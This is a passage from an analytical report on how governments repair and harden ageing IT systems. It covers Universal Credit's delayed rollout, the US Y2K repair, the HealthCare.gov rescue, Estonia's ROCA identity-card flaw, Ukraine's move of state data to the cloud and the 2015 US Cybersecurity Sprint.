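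DWP was therefore changing the rules and the software together. Its programmers did not have to reproduce every old rule, as the IRS must, but they also could not test the new system by running it alongside an old one and checking that the payments matched. The design also depended on another new system, through which HMRC would send DWP data on employees' earnings every month.

### The contractors' version

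In November 2010 the government said that claims would start in October 2013 and that all eight million households would move to the new benefit by October 2017. It called the work "an IT development of moderate scale", though the software eventually exceeded four million lines of code. David Freud, later a minister in the department, had estimated in 2007 that a new benefit system would take at least eight years. Stephen Brien, who advised the secretary of state, Iain Duncan Smith, told Timmins that the programme had to start before the next election so that a new government could not cancel it. Duncan Smith says civil servants gave him the timetable.

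Contractors began building the system before the rules were settled in March 2013. DWP was also trying agile development, in which programmers build and test software in small steps. It had no experience with this method and was running 11 other major projects at the same time.

In January 2013 government reviewers spent two weeks examining the programme. Tom Loosemore, who led their visit to the developers, recalls a supplier's employee begging them not to put the system online because it was "a complete security disaster". Although the software was new, Loosemore's team concluded that DWP could not launch it as a digital service.

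In February ministers and officials cut off development funding and all but restarted the programme, a decision known as the reset. The National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013) found that DWP had spent over £300 million on systems whose value it could not yet assess. Even so, the department's *Response to the NAO report 'Universal Credit'* (2013) promised to finish "on time by 2017 and within budget". By late 2014 the department had written off or written down about £130 million of software.

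### Two versions at once

DWP took its first claims in April 2013 at one pilot site instead of the planned four, using the contractors' software. It then dropped the national launch due that October and added six more sites. By February 2014, fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, compared with almost a million in the original plan.

In November 2013 Francis Maude, the minister responsible for government IT, wanted to scrap the contractors' version. Duncan Smith and his officials wanted to keep it running for simple cases while an in-house team built a replacement, and they won. Because of the security problems, staff handled much of the work by telephone, face to face and by hand. In effect, the department hardened the software by keeping the public away from parts of it, but this took a lot of staff time.

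The in-house version was the first system DWP had built for itself in 20 years. DWP hired engineers at above its normal pay rates and had them work with policy, operations and security staff. This group could change the design without renegotiating a contract.

The new version opened in part of Sutton, in south London, in November 2014, with 24 claimants and more than 100 people overseeing them. Sutton's Jobcentres did not all accept every type of new claim until February 2016. By December 2017 DWP trusted the new version enough to close the contractors' version. Nationally, a quarter of Jobcentres adopted the new version over three years, and the rest adopted it over nine months in 2018.

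Building in-house may not be the only reason the programme improved. Neil Couling, the sixth official to lead the programme, took over in September 2014 and stayed for ten years. The department also began expanding Universal Credit in small steps and gave the programme's board an independent chair. These changes came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

### Moving the last claimants

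Universal Credit reached national coverage at the end of 2018, but only for new claims. This was eight years after the announcement, the minimum Freud had estimated. Moving the remaining claimants off the old benefits took another seven and a half years.

The dates in the table come from Timmins, the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), Which?'s *DWP legacy benefits due to end by March 2026* and Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*.

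| Date set | Planned completion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | October 2017 | Original plan |
| 2015 | 2019 | In-house version was taking longer to build |
| 2016 | March 2022 | Benefit cuts required software changes |
| June 2018 | March 2023 | New rules to protect claimants' incomes |
| October 2018 | December 2023 | More time to check readiness for larger volumes |
| July 2019 | September 2024 | Fewer people than expected moved after a change in circumstances |
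| November 2022 | March 2025 | Economic and policy changes, including the pandemic |
| November 2022 | April 2028 | Delay for ESA claimants to save money |
| April 2024 | March 2026 | Government brought the date forward |
| Spring 2026 | June 2026 | More time for vulnerable claimants |

Software problems explain most of the early delay but much less of the later delay. The longest single postponement, to 2028, was a budget decision. Moving ESA claimants later saved an estimated £1 billion because, as a group, they would have received more on Universal Credit. DWP also could not move more than 10,000 people until July 2022, when Parliament lifted that limit.

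DWP made claimants responsible for part of the migration. Rather than simply transferring old claims to the new system, it sent households a notice giving them three months to apply for Universal Credit or lose their old benefit. *Completing the move to Universal Credit* reports that DWP had sent notices to 1.82 million households by the end of March 2026. About 87 percent applied, while 241,000 households did not and lost their old benefits.

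At first DWP expected only 3 percent not to move. Some of those who did not move may no longer have qualified, but interviews with claimants found that some thought the notice did not apply to them or that the department would move them automatically. In 2024 the National Audit Office concluded that DWP did not fully understand why people failed to claim. A count of completed moves would include these closed cases as progress, whether or not the household still needed help.

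The programme's estimated cost rose from £2.0 billion in 2018 to £2.9 billion in December 2023, excluding the cost of moving Employment and Support Allowance claimants. Measures against fraud and error accounted for £415 million of the increase.

### Whether the old systems are off

Tax credits ended in April 2025. The ministerial statement *Abolition of Legacy Benefits* (2026) says DWP finished moving people off Income Support and income-based Jobseeker's Allowance on 31 March 2026, and planned to close income-related ESA and most working-age Housing Benefit on 30 June. Polish Express' news report *Zakończyły się dwa świadczenia w UK, z których korzystały miliony osób* says the department confirmed that it had done so. Timms (2026), the minister in charge, had allowed an exception for a small number of people who needed time to find someone to manage their claim.

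The government planned to finish Universal Credit in just under seven years. It took more than fifteen and a half, and finished eight years and eight months late.

A benefit can end before its computer systems are switched off. The ministerial statement said that moving the Income Support and Jobseeker's Allowance claimants would allow DWP to close "these outdated systems", but it did not say that DWP had closed them. DWP also still needs software to pay the separate versions of Jobseeker's Allowance and ESA for people who have paid enough National Insurance, because those were never part of Universal Credit.

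Councils also still pay Housing Benefit to pensioners and to some people of working age. DWP's *Supported housing residents to keep more of what they earn* (2026) puts the working-age group, who live in supported or temporary housing, at about 315,000. The department planned to change how councils calculate this group's payments in October 2026, so the old benefit will still need rule changes and any necessary security fixes to its software.

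### March and April 2020

In February 2020, 2.9 million people were receiving Universal Credit. DWP then received almost a million claims in a fortnight, and 2.4 million between 1 March and 26 May. Timmins puts the peak at 18 times the normal rate, and the National Audit Office puts it at more than 100,000 claims a day. If both describe the same peak, the normal rate was roughly 39,000 claims a week, and claims in that fortnight arrived at about twelve times the normal rate.

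The website slowed but did not crash. The telephone line did much worse. It received 2.2 million calls in one day, and DWP asked claimants to wait for staff to call them.

Timmins reports the department's claim that it made about 93 percent of payments on time. Asked about late March and April, the minister Quince (2020) gave a figure of 90 percent in *Universal Credit*, but cited only the "latest statistics". His figure may have predated the surge, since the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2020) gives the same 90 percent for first payments in February. The 93 percent is the better estimate for the crisis, though the department was reporting on its own performance.

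To keep paying benefits, DWP moved 10,000 staff to Universal Credit, most of them working from home, and bought 25,000 laptops. It stopped requiring claimants to look for work, stopped recovering old benefit debts and closed Jobcentres to all but essential cases. It also halted development of Universal Credit and suspended the programme's board.

DWP also eased online security checks and suspended other controls so that it could process claims quickly without meeting claimants. The National Audit Office found that fraud and error increased. The Joint Public Issues Team, a church campaign group, said the error rate was already 10.5 percent before the pandemic, not counting organised fraud against advance payments. The surge in claims also brought in many self-employed people, whose identity and earnings take DWP longer to check.

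Some of the £415 million for measures against fraud and error may therefore be a delayed cost of paying people quickly in 2020. DWP had relaxed the checks within weeks, but it expected its spending on the programme, including these measures, to peak in 2024-25.

### Comparison with the US states

Universal Credit was a single national system that DWP had rebuilt late, and it kept paying while many US states fell behind. But the payment figures are not directly comparable. The American standard is a first payment within 21 days, while Universal Credit claimants wait at least five weeks, so even an on-time British payment would have missed the American deadline. The longer wait gave DWP more time to process each claim. Claimants who could not wait could ask for an advance and repay it later.

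The clearest evidence that software mattered comes from within Britain. On 20 March 2020 the government announced an extra £20 a week for people on Universal Credit, and DWP began paying it on 6 April, 17 days later. People on the old benefits did not get the £20. Timmins reports that this was because safely changing the payment systems for those benefits would have taken many months. The same department ran both sets of systems under the same ministers, so differences between countries cannot explain the gap. But leaving out the old benefits also saved money, so the age of the software may not have been the only reason.

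It is harder to know whether the old benefits could have handled the surge in claims. Timmins argues they could not, because people claimed them through offices that the lockdown would have closed. The old computers themselves might have coped, as mainframes did in several US states.

Britain also had advantages unrelated to software. DWP, as one large department, could move thousands of employees from other work, while state agencies entered the pandemic after a decade of falling federal funding. Britain's furlough scheme, which subsidized the wages of workers who stayed on their employers' payrolls, probably kept some people from needing to claim.

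Universal Credit's entry rules were simpler for this purpose because eligibility depends mainly on a household's present income and circumstances, while a US state has to check a worker's past wages and why the job ended. Universal Credit also covered self-employed people already, whereas the states had to start a new programme for them.

Online claims helped once the offices closed. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that people in the early pilot had started over 90 percent of new claims online. Some US states also took claims online, but their websites failed, so a web form alone was not enough.

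The timing of the pandemic also helped DWP. ICAEW's *Universal Credit improves but attracts NAO criticism* (2020) reports that the share of new claimants paid on time had risen from 55 percent in 2017 to 90 percent. If the same surge in claims had come three years earlier, DWP would still have been running both versions of Universal Credit and paying many new claimants late.

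## The year 2000 repair of US federal systems

In the late 1990s, US federal agencies repaired about 4,000 of their most important computer systems in roughly three years, whereas Britain took more than fifteen years to replace six benefits with one. The agencies left most of the old programs in place. They had to finish by 31 December 1999 because many of the programs could not handle later dates.

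### The fault and the ways to repair it

For decades, programmers stored a year as two digits, so 97 meant 1997. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for agencies, explains that this saved storage and money. But the programs treated every year as beginning with 19, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. People called this the year 2000 problem, or Y2K.

Suppose a benefits program works out a claimant's age by subtracting the two-digit year of birth from the two-digit current year. For someone born in 1962, it correctly calculates 99 − 62 = 37 in 1999, but in 2004 it calculates 04 − 62 = −58. According to OMB's *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000* (1997), a faulty system might reject a valid entry, produce a wrong result or stop running. Programs that sort claims by filing date would also put claims from 2000 ahead of those from 1999, because 00 comes before 99.

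One way to repair the fault is to store all four digits of the year. This fix lasts, but programmers have to convert every record and every program that reads it. They also have to deal with every outside system that still sends two digits.

Windowing is quicker because it leaves the stored data alone and changes only how the program reads it. The program might read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. In 2004 it then gets these results:

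- For a claimant born in 1962, it calculates 2004 − 1962 = 42, which is right.
- For a claimant born in 1948, it reads 48 as 2048 and calculates 2004 − 2048 = −44, which is wrong.

Windowing therefore works for the date of a recent payment but not for a pensioner's date of birth. It also only postpones the fault, because in 2050 this program will read 50 as 1950.

Neither method is difficult to program, but finding all the dates was hard because many government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, and some of their programs had millions of lines of code.

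### What the agencies did

Agencies began by listing their systems. John Koskinen, who led the president's council on Y2K, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory before then, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Agencies then ranked the systems, identified the "mission-critical" ones (roughly, core systems), and decided whether to repair, replace or retire each one.

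Much of the work came after programmers had changed the code. By November 1998 agencies had rewritten the code of 90 percent of the mission-critical systems under repair but had put only 52 percent back into service, according to OMB's *8th Quarterly Report* (1999). The other rewritten systems still needed testing or installation. Willemssen, a GAO director, cited an estimate in testimony to Congress that testing could take up to 40 percent of a project's time and resources (*Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, 1997).

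Inspectors general also reviewed the agencies' work, and contractors who had not made the repairs retested them. At the Defense Department alone, auditors issued more than 200 reports. Every large agency wrote plans for continuing its work if a system failed, and many banned all other software changes in the last weeks of 1999.

OMB published each agency's progress every quarter from 1997 and sorted the agencies into three groups, with the worst performers in the first. A congressional subcommittee also graded them. In November 1998 its chairman gave the government a D overall, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998). The Department of Energy said these report cards got its senior managers' attention.

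The White House also pressured agencies through OMB, which made funding for their other technology projects depend on their Y2K progress. The Agriculture Department stopped technology purchases above $25,000 unless they were for Y2K or an emergency. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which paid to fix problems that agencies discovered late. Agencies could also rehire retired programmers without the usual cut in their pay or military pension.

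The FAA made fast progress under this pressure. In November 1997, OMB reported that the FAA had assessed only 38 percent of its systems and had just found another 245 that it considered critical. Two months later, GAO found that the agency had no central Y2K programme and no schedule. The FAA then set up a strong programme office and finished work on most of its systems in June 1999, about a year and a half after GAO's warning. The agency had broken up its failed Advanced Automation System only five years earlier.

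### How fast they went

The table covers the 24 largest agencies. Its figures come mainly from OMB's quarterly reports, including the *5th Quarterly Report* (1998), *9th Quarterly Report* (1999) and *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). The first row comes from Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997), and the November 1998 count comes from Route Fifty.

| Date | Mission-critical systems | Share ready (percent) | Not ready |
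|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21 | About 6,040 |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27 | 6,293 |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40 | 4,422 |
| November 1998 | 6,696 | 61 | About 2,610 |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | 79 | 1,354 |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93 | 410 |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9 | 8 |

The share of systems that were not ready fell from 79 percent to 0.13 percent in 2.58 years. The formula used earlier for GAO's list of urgent old systems gives a completion rate of r = ln(79 ÷ 0.13) ÷ 2.58, or about 2.5 a year. At this rate, agencies finished about 92 percent of the remaining systems each year, compared with about 10 percent for GAO's list.

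But the rate rose sharply, from about a quarter of the remaining systems in the year to May 1998 to almost 90 percent of those left in the following year. Comparing the time needed for half of the work is therefore safer. Agencies took 18 months to halve the share of systems that were not ready, while the projects on GAO's list would need about seven years.

Some of the apparent progress came from agencies shortening their lists of mission-critical systems. They could decide for themselves which systems qualified, and the total fell by 2,414 between November 1997 and December 1999. OMB attributed an early part of the fall to managers reconsidering what was critical, but an agency could also have improved its figures by reclassifying a late system. Even if agencies had fixed none of those 2,414 systems, they would have finished about 62 percent of the remaining work in those 25 months, compared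 with about 19 percent at the rate for GAO's list. Agencies also reported in December 1999 that over 97 percent of their less important systems were ready.

The early figures were also unreliable. Willemssen warned in 1997 that agencies were reporting on themselves and nobody had independently checked the results. The Army counted 7 percent of its systems as mission-critical, while another part of the Defense Department counted all of its systems. However, the arrival of 2000 tested every system at once, and GAO's list has had no comparable test.

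Some agencies had also been working for much longer than three years. The Social Security Administration started in 1989 and was among the first to finish. It spent only $39.5 million from fiscal year 1996 onwards, less than half a percent of the government's total.

OMB at first asked agencies to finish by November 1999. Willemssen pointed out that 15 of the 24 agencies planned to finish in November or December, which left almost no time for delays. OMB then moved the deadline up to March 1999. By then 92 percent of systems were ready, according to GAO (1999), and agencies had nine months left to finish the rest.

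### Repairs, replacements and cost

Agencies repaired far more systems than they replaced. In August 1997 they planned to repair 62 percent of 8,562 systems (about 5,300), replace 13 percent (about 1,100) and retire 5 percent (about 430), according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997). The final numbers were lower because the list shrank. By May 1999 OMB counted 4,068 systems that had originally needed repair, about two-thirds of those still on the list. The remaining third includes systems that were ready from the start, so it does not show how many systems agencies replaced or retired.

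Replacements were harder to oversee. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) warned that neither OMB nor Congress had enough information to judge how replacement projects were progressing. Some agencies repaired old systems they were already replacing, which cost more but meant that a late replacement would not stop the service.

The estimated cost rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.38 billion in December 1999. About half of this was for fiscal year 1999. The total includes less important systems and equipment such as air conditioning, but leaves out the federal share of repairs to state systems.

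Agencies also put off other work to pay for the repair, which kept old systems running but delayed the replacement of some of them. In 1997 OMB said agencies were taking money from modernization because an upgrade would be useless if the basic system failed. The US Agency for International Development delayed its modernization programme. In 2000 GAO expected agencies to begin a series of large projects they had postponed for Y2K.

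### Whether the work was needed

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A Defense Department ground station that processed satellite intelligence failed and took until 3 January to recover fully. An FAA system that warns of dangerous winds near the ground stopped at eight sites for about two hours. In Oregon, a fault delayed some benefit payments by a day. A few more failures occurred on 29 February, because 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Louisiana's system for checking who was eligible for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected the date and was out of service for about ten hours.

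Sceptics argued that much of the money had been wasted, and their best evidence came from abroad. In late 1999 the president's council thought telephone and power failures were a real possibility in less developed countries, and the State Department let embassy staff leave Russia, Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine. The serious failures did not happen, although many of the countries that caused concern had spent far less on repairs than the United States. Nor was there a wave of failures among the many small businesses that had prepared late or not at all. On this view, agencies could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

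In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the US government, Koskinen said the date change had gone smoothly because the repairs had worked. He was judging his own programme, and success in the United States cannot by itself explain why countries that did little also avoided serious trouble. But countries that relied less on computers had less to repair, and suppliers had already corrected many of the products that late starters used. GAO cites a Senate committee's finding that companies and countries that began late gained enormously from what others had shared.

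Waiting would also have been riskier for a government than for a small business. Agencies repaired the faults of January 2000 quickly because the faults were few and staff were standing by. If hundreds of systems had failed in the same week, agencies would have competed for the same programmers while people waited for their benefits.

The sceptics have a stronger case about equipment. Of more than 10,000 products on a federal list of building systems, about 3 percent had the fault, and the few problems in lifts did not affect how they ran. Repairing the main tax and payment systems was almost certainly worth the cost, but some of the other spending probably was not. It is hard to say how much, because every large agency repaired its systems, leaving none for comparison.

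### How closely the repair resembles hardening

The Y2K repair is strong evidence that agencies can change thousands of old systems quickly without replacing them. Some of the preparation was also useful for security. The Environmental Protection Agency got its first full inventory of hardware and software, and the State Department's contingency plans covered system failures from any cause.

But Y2K was an unusually simple problem. When OMB commented on GAO's review in 2000, it argued that a finite problem with a fixed deadline was much easier to manage than security, where the threat changes rapidly. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique, but thought the same strong central leadership would also help with security.

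Programmers knew which defect they were looking for. They could buy tools that searched the code for dates, and OMB credited these tools with easing the shortage of programmers. Programmers could also test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, but no such test can show that a system is free of unknown security flaws. Nobody was trying to get around the date repairs, whereas an attacker who finds one way in closed will look for another. An agency can therefore fix security flaws steadily and still have as many left as when it started.

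The deadline also mattered, because no official could postpone it. In May 1998 a presidential directive gave the country five years to develop the ability to protect its critical infrastructure, but no computer would stop working if the government missed that date. An agency that delays a security repair may go years without an attack, and the delay seems harmless in the meantime.

In September 2000, GAO reported that 24 of the largest federal agencies still had significant security weaknesses. These included poor control over access to sensitive data and over changes to software, and weak or missing plans for keeping services running. The weak continuity plans are surprising, since agencies had just written contingency plans for Y2K. The poor control over software changes is more worrying, because it could let someone hide malicious code among thousands of legitimate repairs.

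The speed of the Y2K repair is therefore most relevant to hardening that makes the same known change to many systems and can test each one for it. One example is phishing-resistant sign-in, which the IRS has introduced on most of its systems. Another is installing a supplier's fix for a published flaw, but attackers may begin using a flaw within days of its publication, while agencies had almost three years between OMB's first Y2K plan and the deadline.

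## HealthCare.gov, Estonian identity cards and Ukrainian state data

Governments had much less time to respond to three later emergencies than they had for the Y2K repair. HealthCare.gov, a US health insurance website, failed on the day it opened in 2013. In 2017, researchers told Estonia that the chips in about 750,000 of its identity cards produced weak keys. In 2022, the Russian invasion put Ukraine's data centres within reach of missiles. Each government had at least a partial solution within about two months. These cases are well known because the repairs worked, so they do not show how often emergency repairs succeed.

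### The HealthCare.gov rescue

Americans use HealthCare.gov to buy private health insurance if their state does not run its own marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), opened the site on 1 October 2013. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as CMS had expected, and outages began within two hours. Only six people managed to choose a plan that day, according to a case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017).

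Heavy demand was only part of the problem. Visitors had to create an account first, and the account system was too small because its contractor, QSSI, had not known that every visitor would need an account. Programmers also had to go through the account system, so until it worked they could not see how bad the errors in the main software were. Contractors monitored their own parts of the site from separate command centres, and nobody could see the whole site. A federal government shutdown also began that morning and left key CMS offices with about a third of their staff for 16 days.

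On 22 October the department announced a new leader for the repair, and engineers from technology companies joined the work. They and CMS decided to fix the existing code because starting again would have taken too long. CMS brought its own staff, the contractors and the outside engineers together in one command centre and made QSSI responsible for coordinating them. It also bought tools to monitor the site. One of the outside engineers recalled that before then, the team often found out from CNN that the site was down.

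By the end of November the team had made more than 400 software fixes, most of them after 9 November. It had also added 12 servers for the main database and separate hardware for registration. The table compares the site before and after, using CMS's *HealthCare.gov Progress and Performance Report* (2013).

| Measure | Before | End of November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the site was available | 42.9 percent (week of 2 November) | 95.1 percent |
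| Average response time | 8 seconds (late October) | Under 1 second |
| Pages that failed or timed out | About 6 percent (October) | About 0.75 percent |

CMS said the site could now handle 50,000 users at once, while the HHS Office of Inspector General puts the figure at more than 35,000. CMS's claim was about right by the last day to sign up for cover starting in January, when the site had 49,156 users at once. But 50,000 was a fifth of the demand on launch day. At the busiest times, CMS held visitors in an online queue, which it used twice in the first week of December, according to its director of communications (Bataille, 2013).

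The repaired site still did not work for everyone. The Hospitalist's *Feds make significant progress on HealthCare.gov* reports that about 80 percent of users could complete an application and enrol, which was CMS's target. Leavitt Partners' *Health Insurance Marketplace Update* (2013), a consultancy's presentation, reports continuing problems with the files used to notify insurers of who had enrolled. In February 2014 the system could not resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records. The automated system for paying insurers, due at launch, was still incomplete in early 2016.

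The rescue team started with a site that was mostly written, contractors who knew the code, and existing links to the IRS and the Social Security Administration, so it did not have to build a marketplace in two months. Replacing the log-in system alone took much longer. CMS hired developers to build a new one in late 2013, but it was not ready for the next enrolment period and did not fully take over until March 2015.

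This was a repair, and it showed little about whether the site was secure. CMS had launched HealthCare.gov with only an interim authorization to operate, and none of the measures it published on 1 December concerned security. In mid-2014 a hacker got into a test server, though CMS knew of no stolen personal data.

### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to log in to online services and make legally binding signatures. In 2017 the state offered about 1,500 services online and private organisations about 5,000, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) by the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency responsible for the security of these services. Anyone who worked out a card's private key could have logged in and signed as its owner.

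The cards used a method called RSA, in which the chip picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get N, which is part of the public key. Anyone who can split N into p and q can work out the private key. If the chip chooses the primes randomly and each is about 300 digits long, no known computer can split N in a useful time.

Finding such large primes is slow work for a small chip, so its manufacturer, Infineon, used a shortcut. The chip only considered numbers of this form:

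p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The chip varied only k and a.

If M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime could leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but this formula could produce only 12 of them. With 126 primes instead of four, the formula allows only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders. The remainders of N are restricted in the same way, so an attacker can tell from the public key alone that a card is weak.

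The attacker then has to find a. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by a company that worked on the fix, says that trying every value would take about 2^254 attempts. But Don Coppersmith's algorithm can recover a prime from partial information about it. The researchers could therefore use a smaller number in place of M, which cut the search to about 2^34 values, or 17 billion.

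*ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the research group that found the flaw, estimates that breaking one key of the length used on the cards would take about 141 years on a single processor core and cost $20,000 to $40,000. But CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) calculated that 1,000 rented machines could do it in 17 days at most. At $20,000 each, breaking one key on each of 750,000 cards would have cost $15 billion, so the main danger was to selected people, such as officials or company directors.

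### From notice to update

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing it. They told RIA on 30 August. Austria had earlier cancelled its own affected certificates and issued a warning, but RIA decided that the problem did not concern Estonia. Gemalto, which made the cards, said it had told Estonia in June, but the Estonian newspaper Postimees reports that officials called that information very vague.

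Within six days RIA had restricted access to the database of public keys, which an attacker would need to target a card. RIA announced this on 5 September in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). It said then that the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards", according to a timeline by the digital rights group EDRi, *Estonian eID article* (2017).

Cybernetica estimated that designing, certifying and distributing new cards would take at least a year. But the chip could also use elliptic curve cryptography, which does not rely on the faulty way of choosing primes. The engineers changed the card's software to use it, and they and others adapted computer drivers and the websites that accepted the card. RIA released the update on 25 October, 56 days after the notice.

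The researchers had announced the flaw publicly nine days earlier. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) uses the flaw as a case study of how quickly others can develop an attack from a limited disclosure. Estonia had been told privately 47 days before the announcement. If it had learned of the flaw when the public did, the same 56 days of work would have ended in December.

General updating began on 31 October and immediately ran into technical problems. On 2 November the government decided to suspend the certificates that let the affected cards work online. Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight* reports that only 40,000 cards had been updated by then, 15,000 of them remotely that day. Someone had started offering malware to exploit the flaw, though officials did not know whether it worked. The suspension took effect at midnight on 3 November, 65 days after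 the notice, and covered about 760,000 cards. For the first weekend, only 35,000 people who relied on the card for work, such as doctors, could update remotely.

The table shows how many owners updated their cards. The shares are approximate because RIA's totals for affected or suspended cards range from 740,000 to 800,000.

| Date | Cards updated | Share of 800,000 cards (percent) |
|---|---|---|
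| 2 November 2017 | 40,000 | 5 |
| 8 December 2017 | 327,000 | 41 |
| 22 December 2017 | 352,000 | 44 |
| 28 March 2018 | 471,000 | 59 |
| 31 March 2018 | 494,000 | 62 |

Many of the other cards belonged to people who never used them online. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that 95 percent of electronically used cards had the update. On 1 April the authorities permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards, about 30,000 of which had been used online at least once.

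The suspension removed the danger for everyone at once. The update restored people's online services, but getting it onto the cards took much longer than 56 days. RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017) reports that 220,000 cards in active online use still lacked the update seven weeks after the suspension.

### What Estonia already had

Estonia could update cards remotely because it had already built the means to do so. RIA's *Remote updating of Estonian ID card certificates begins today* (2016) describes a programme to update 155,000 cards in its first phase and another 264,000 from that April. The chip also supported the alternative cryptography before anyone knew that Estonia would need it. Mobile-ID, which lets people identify themselves with a phone, had already switched to elliptic curves, so much of the software that accepted the cards was ready for the change.

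This preparation saved many trips to government offices. By 28 March, owners had updated 339,000 cards remotely and 132,000 at service points, according to RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018). In Slovakia, which used the same chips, every cardholder had to go to an office. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) notes that Estonia could also suspend certificates and let people renew them, while other countries revoked theirs.

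But RIA had designed remote updating for gradual use, and its head admitted that the agency could not expand the capacity in time. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reports that owners of a group of older cards had to take them to a service point. The update also left about 1,200 cards unusable. Software for encrypting documents with the new keys only entered pilot testing on 21 December, almost two months after the update. People without Mobile-ID still depended on a single card for most online services.

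### Ukraine's data

Before 2022, Ukrainian law required some government data to stay on servers inside the country, so Russian missiles or troops could have destroyed both the original records and their backups. In February 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament passed a law that let agencies keep this data in the cloud, including outside the country's own data centres.

Staff from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, met Ukrainian officials at the embassy in London on 24 February, the day of the invasion. The Stack reports that the company had storage devices in Ukraine within 48 hours. The first three, each about the size of a suitcase, came through Poland. Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* says copying began three days after the invasion started and about ten days after parliament changed the law.

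Ukraine eventually moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data. The Irish Times (2022) reported that total by early December 2022 and said the data ranged from birth certificates to land registries. But the total includes data from private companies, according to Panfilovych's *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies*. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) describes the critical government data in terabytes, and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, so the records the state most needed may have been a small part of the total.

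The first copies took days, but Futurescot described the move as still under way months into the war. By then it had covered 27 ministries and 18 universities in some form and included 61 government migrations. The number of migrations is a poor measure of how ready services are to run from abroad, because an agency may have moved its whole service or only stored a copy of its data.

Much of what Ukraine needed already existed. Its registers were digital, so clerks did not have to scan paper land titles during an invasion, and Amazon already sold the storage devices and data-centre space. Liam Maxwell, who led Amazon's work with governments, had been working with Ukraine for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). The emergency work was to choose the data, get the devices into the country, copy the records and send them abroad, and nobody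 had to rewrite the programs that used them.

Moving the data abroad protected it well against physical destruction. A copy abroad does not fix flaws in the software, and an intruder with a stolen administrator's password may be able to delete data in a foreign data centre as easily as in Kyiv. The move also made the state dependent on a foreign company. Most of the figures come from Amazon, which had a commercial interest in the story. The Ukrainian minister who praised the company most warmly did so at its conference, where he signed an agreement for its continued support.

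### Emergency repairs that failed or dragged on

When an emergency repair fails, people tend to remember only the disaster that followed. CMS attempted such a repair on HealthCare.gov in the two months before its launch. In August 2013 the head of CMS put the agency's chief operating officer in charge of the project, but set no clear agenda and did not tell the whole team. CMS dropped the Spanish-language and small-business sites so that developers could focus on the main one, although developers and testers said they were already months behind. In late September CMS asked for double the computing capacity. The HHS Office of Inspector General judged these corrections too weak and too late.

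The successful repair took about as long, at the same agency and with largely the same code and contractors. Better management explains much of the difference, since CMS had ignored warnings before the launch and had nobody with a clear view of the whole project. But the second team also had advantages that better management could not have given the first, because real users were exposing the faults and the failure was too public to deny. A team trying to secure a system before an attack has neither advantage.

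Estonia was also much slower to deal with another flaw in the same cards. The manufacturer had generated the private keys of more than 70,000 cards outside the chip and copied them onto it, although the keys were never supposed to exist anywhere else. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that RIA learned of this in February 2017, six months before it heard about the weak primes. About 12,500 of these cards were still in use when the authorities disclosed the problem in 2018. The authorities cancelled the certificates on 1 June 2018, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia cancels security certificates of 12,500 electronic ID-cards* (2018). That was about 16 months after the warning, compared with 65 days to take the 760,000 cards with weak primes offline.

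## Security orders that harden government systems without replacing them

Governments also order security changes across all their agencies at once. In the United States, OMB sends agencies memos on the president's behalf, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues binding operational directives that civilian agencies must follow. The armed forces and the intelligence agencies have their own rules. The memos and directives come with deadlines, and for some of them officials or outside researchers have counted how many users, domains or systems complied. These counts are the most direct evidence of how fast a government can harden systems it keeps.

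### The 30-day sprint of 2015

In June and July 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had stolen federal personnel files and background-check records on more than 21 million people. The intruders had used a contractor's log-in details to get in.

The government's response, the Cybersecurity Sprint, began on 12 June, according to an OMB memo. Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, gave agencies 30 days to patch critical vulnerabilities, look for signs of intruders and identify their most important information. He also told them to reduce the number of privileged users, such as administrators who can change a system's settings, and to expand strong authentication, which usually meant signing in with a chip card and a PIN instead of a password.

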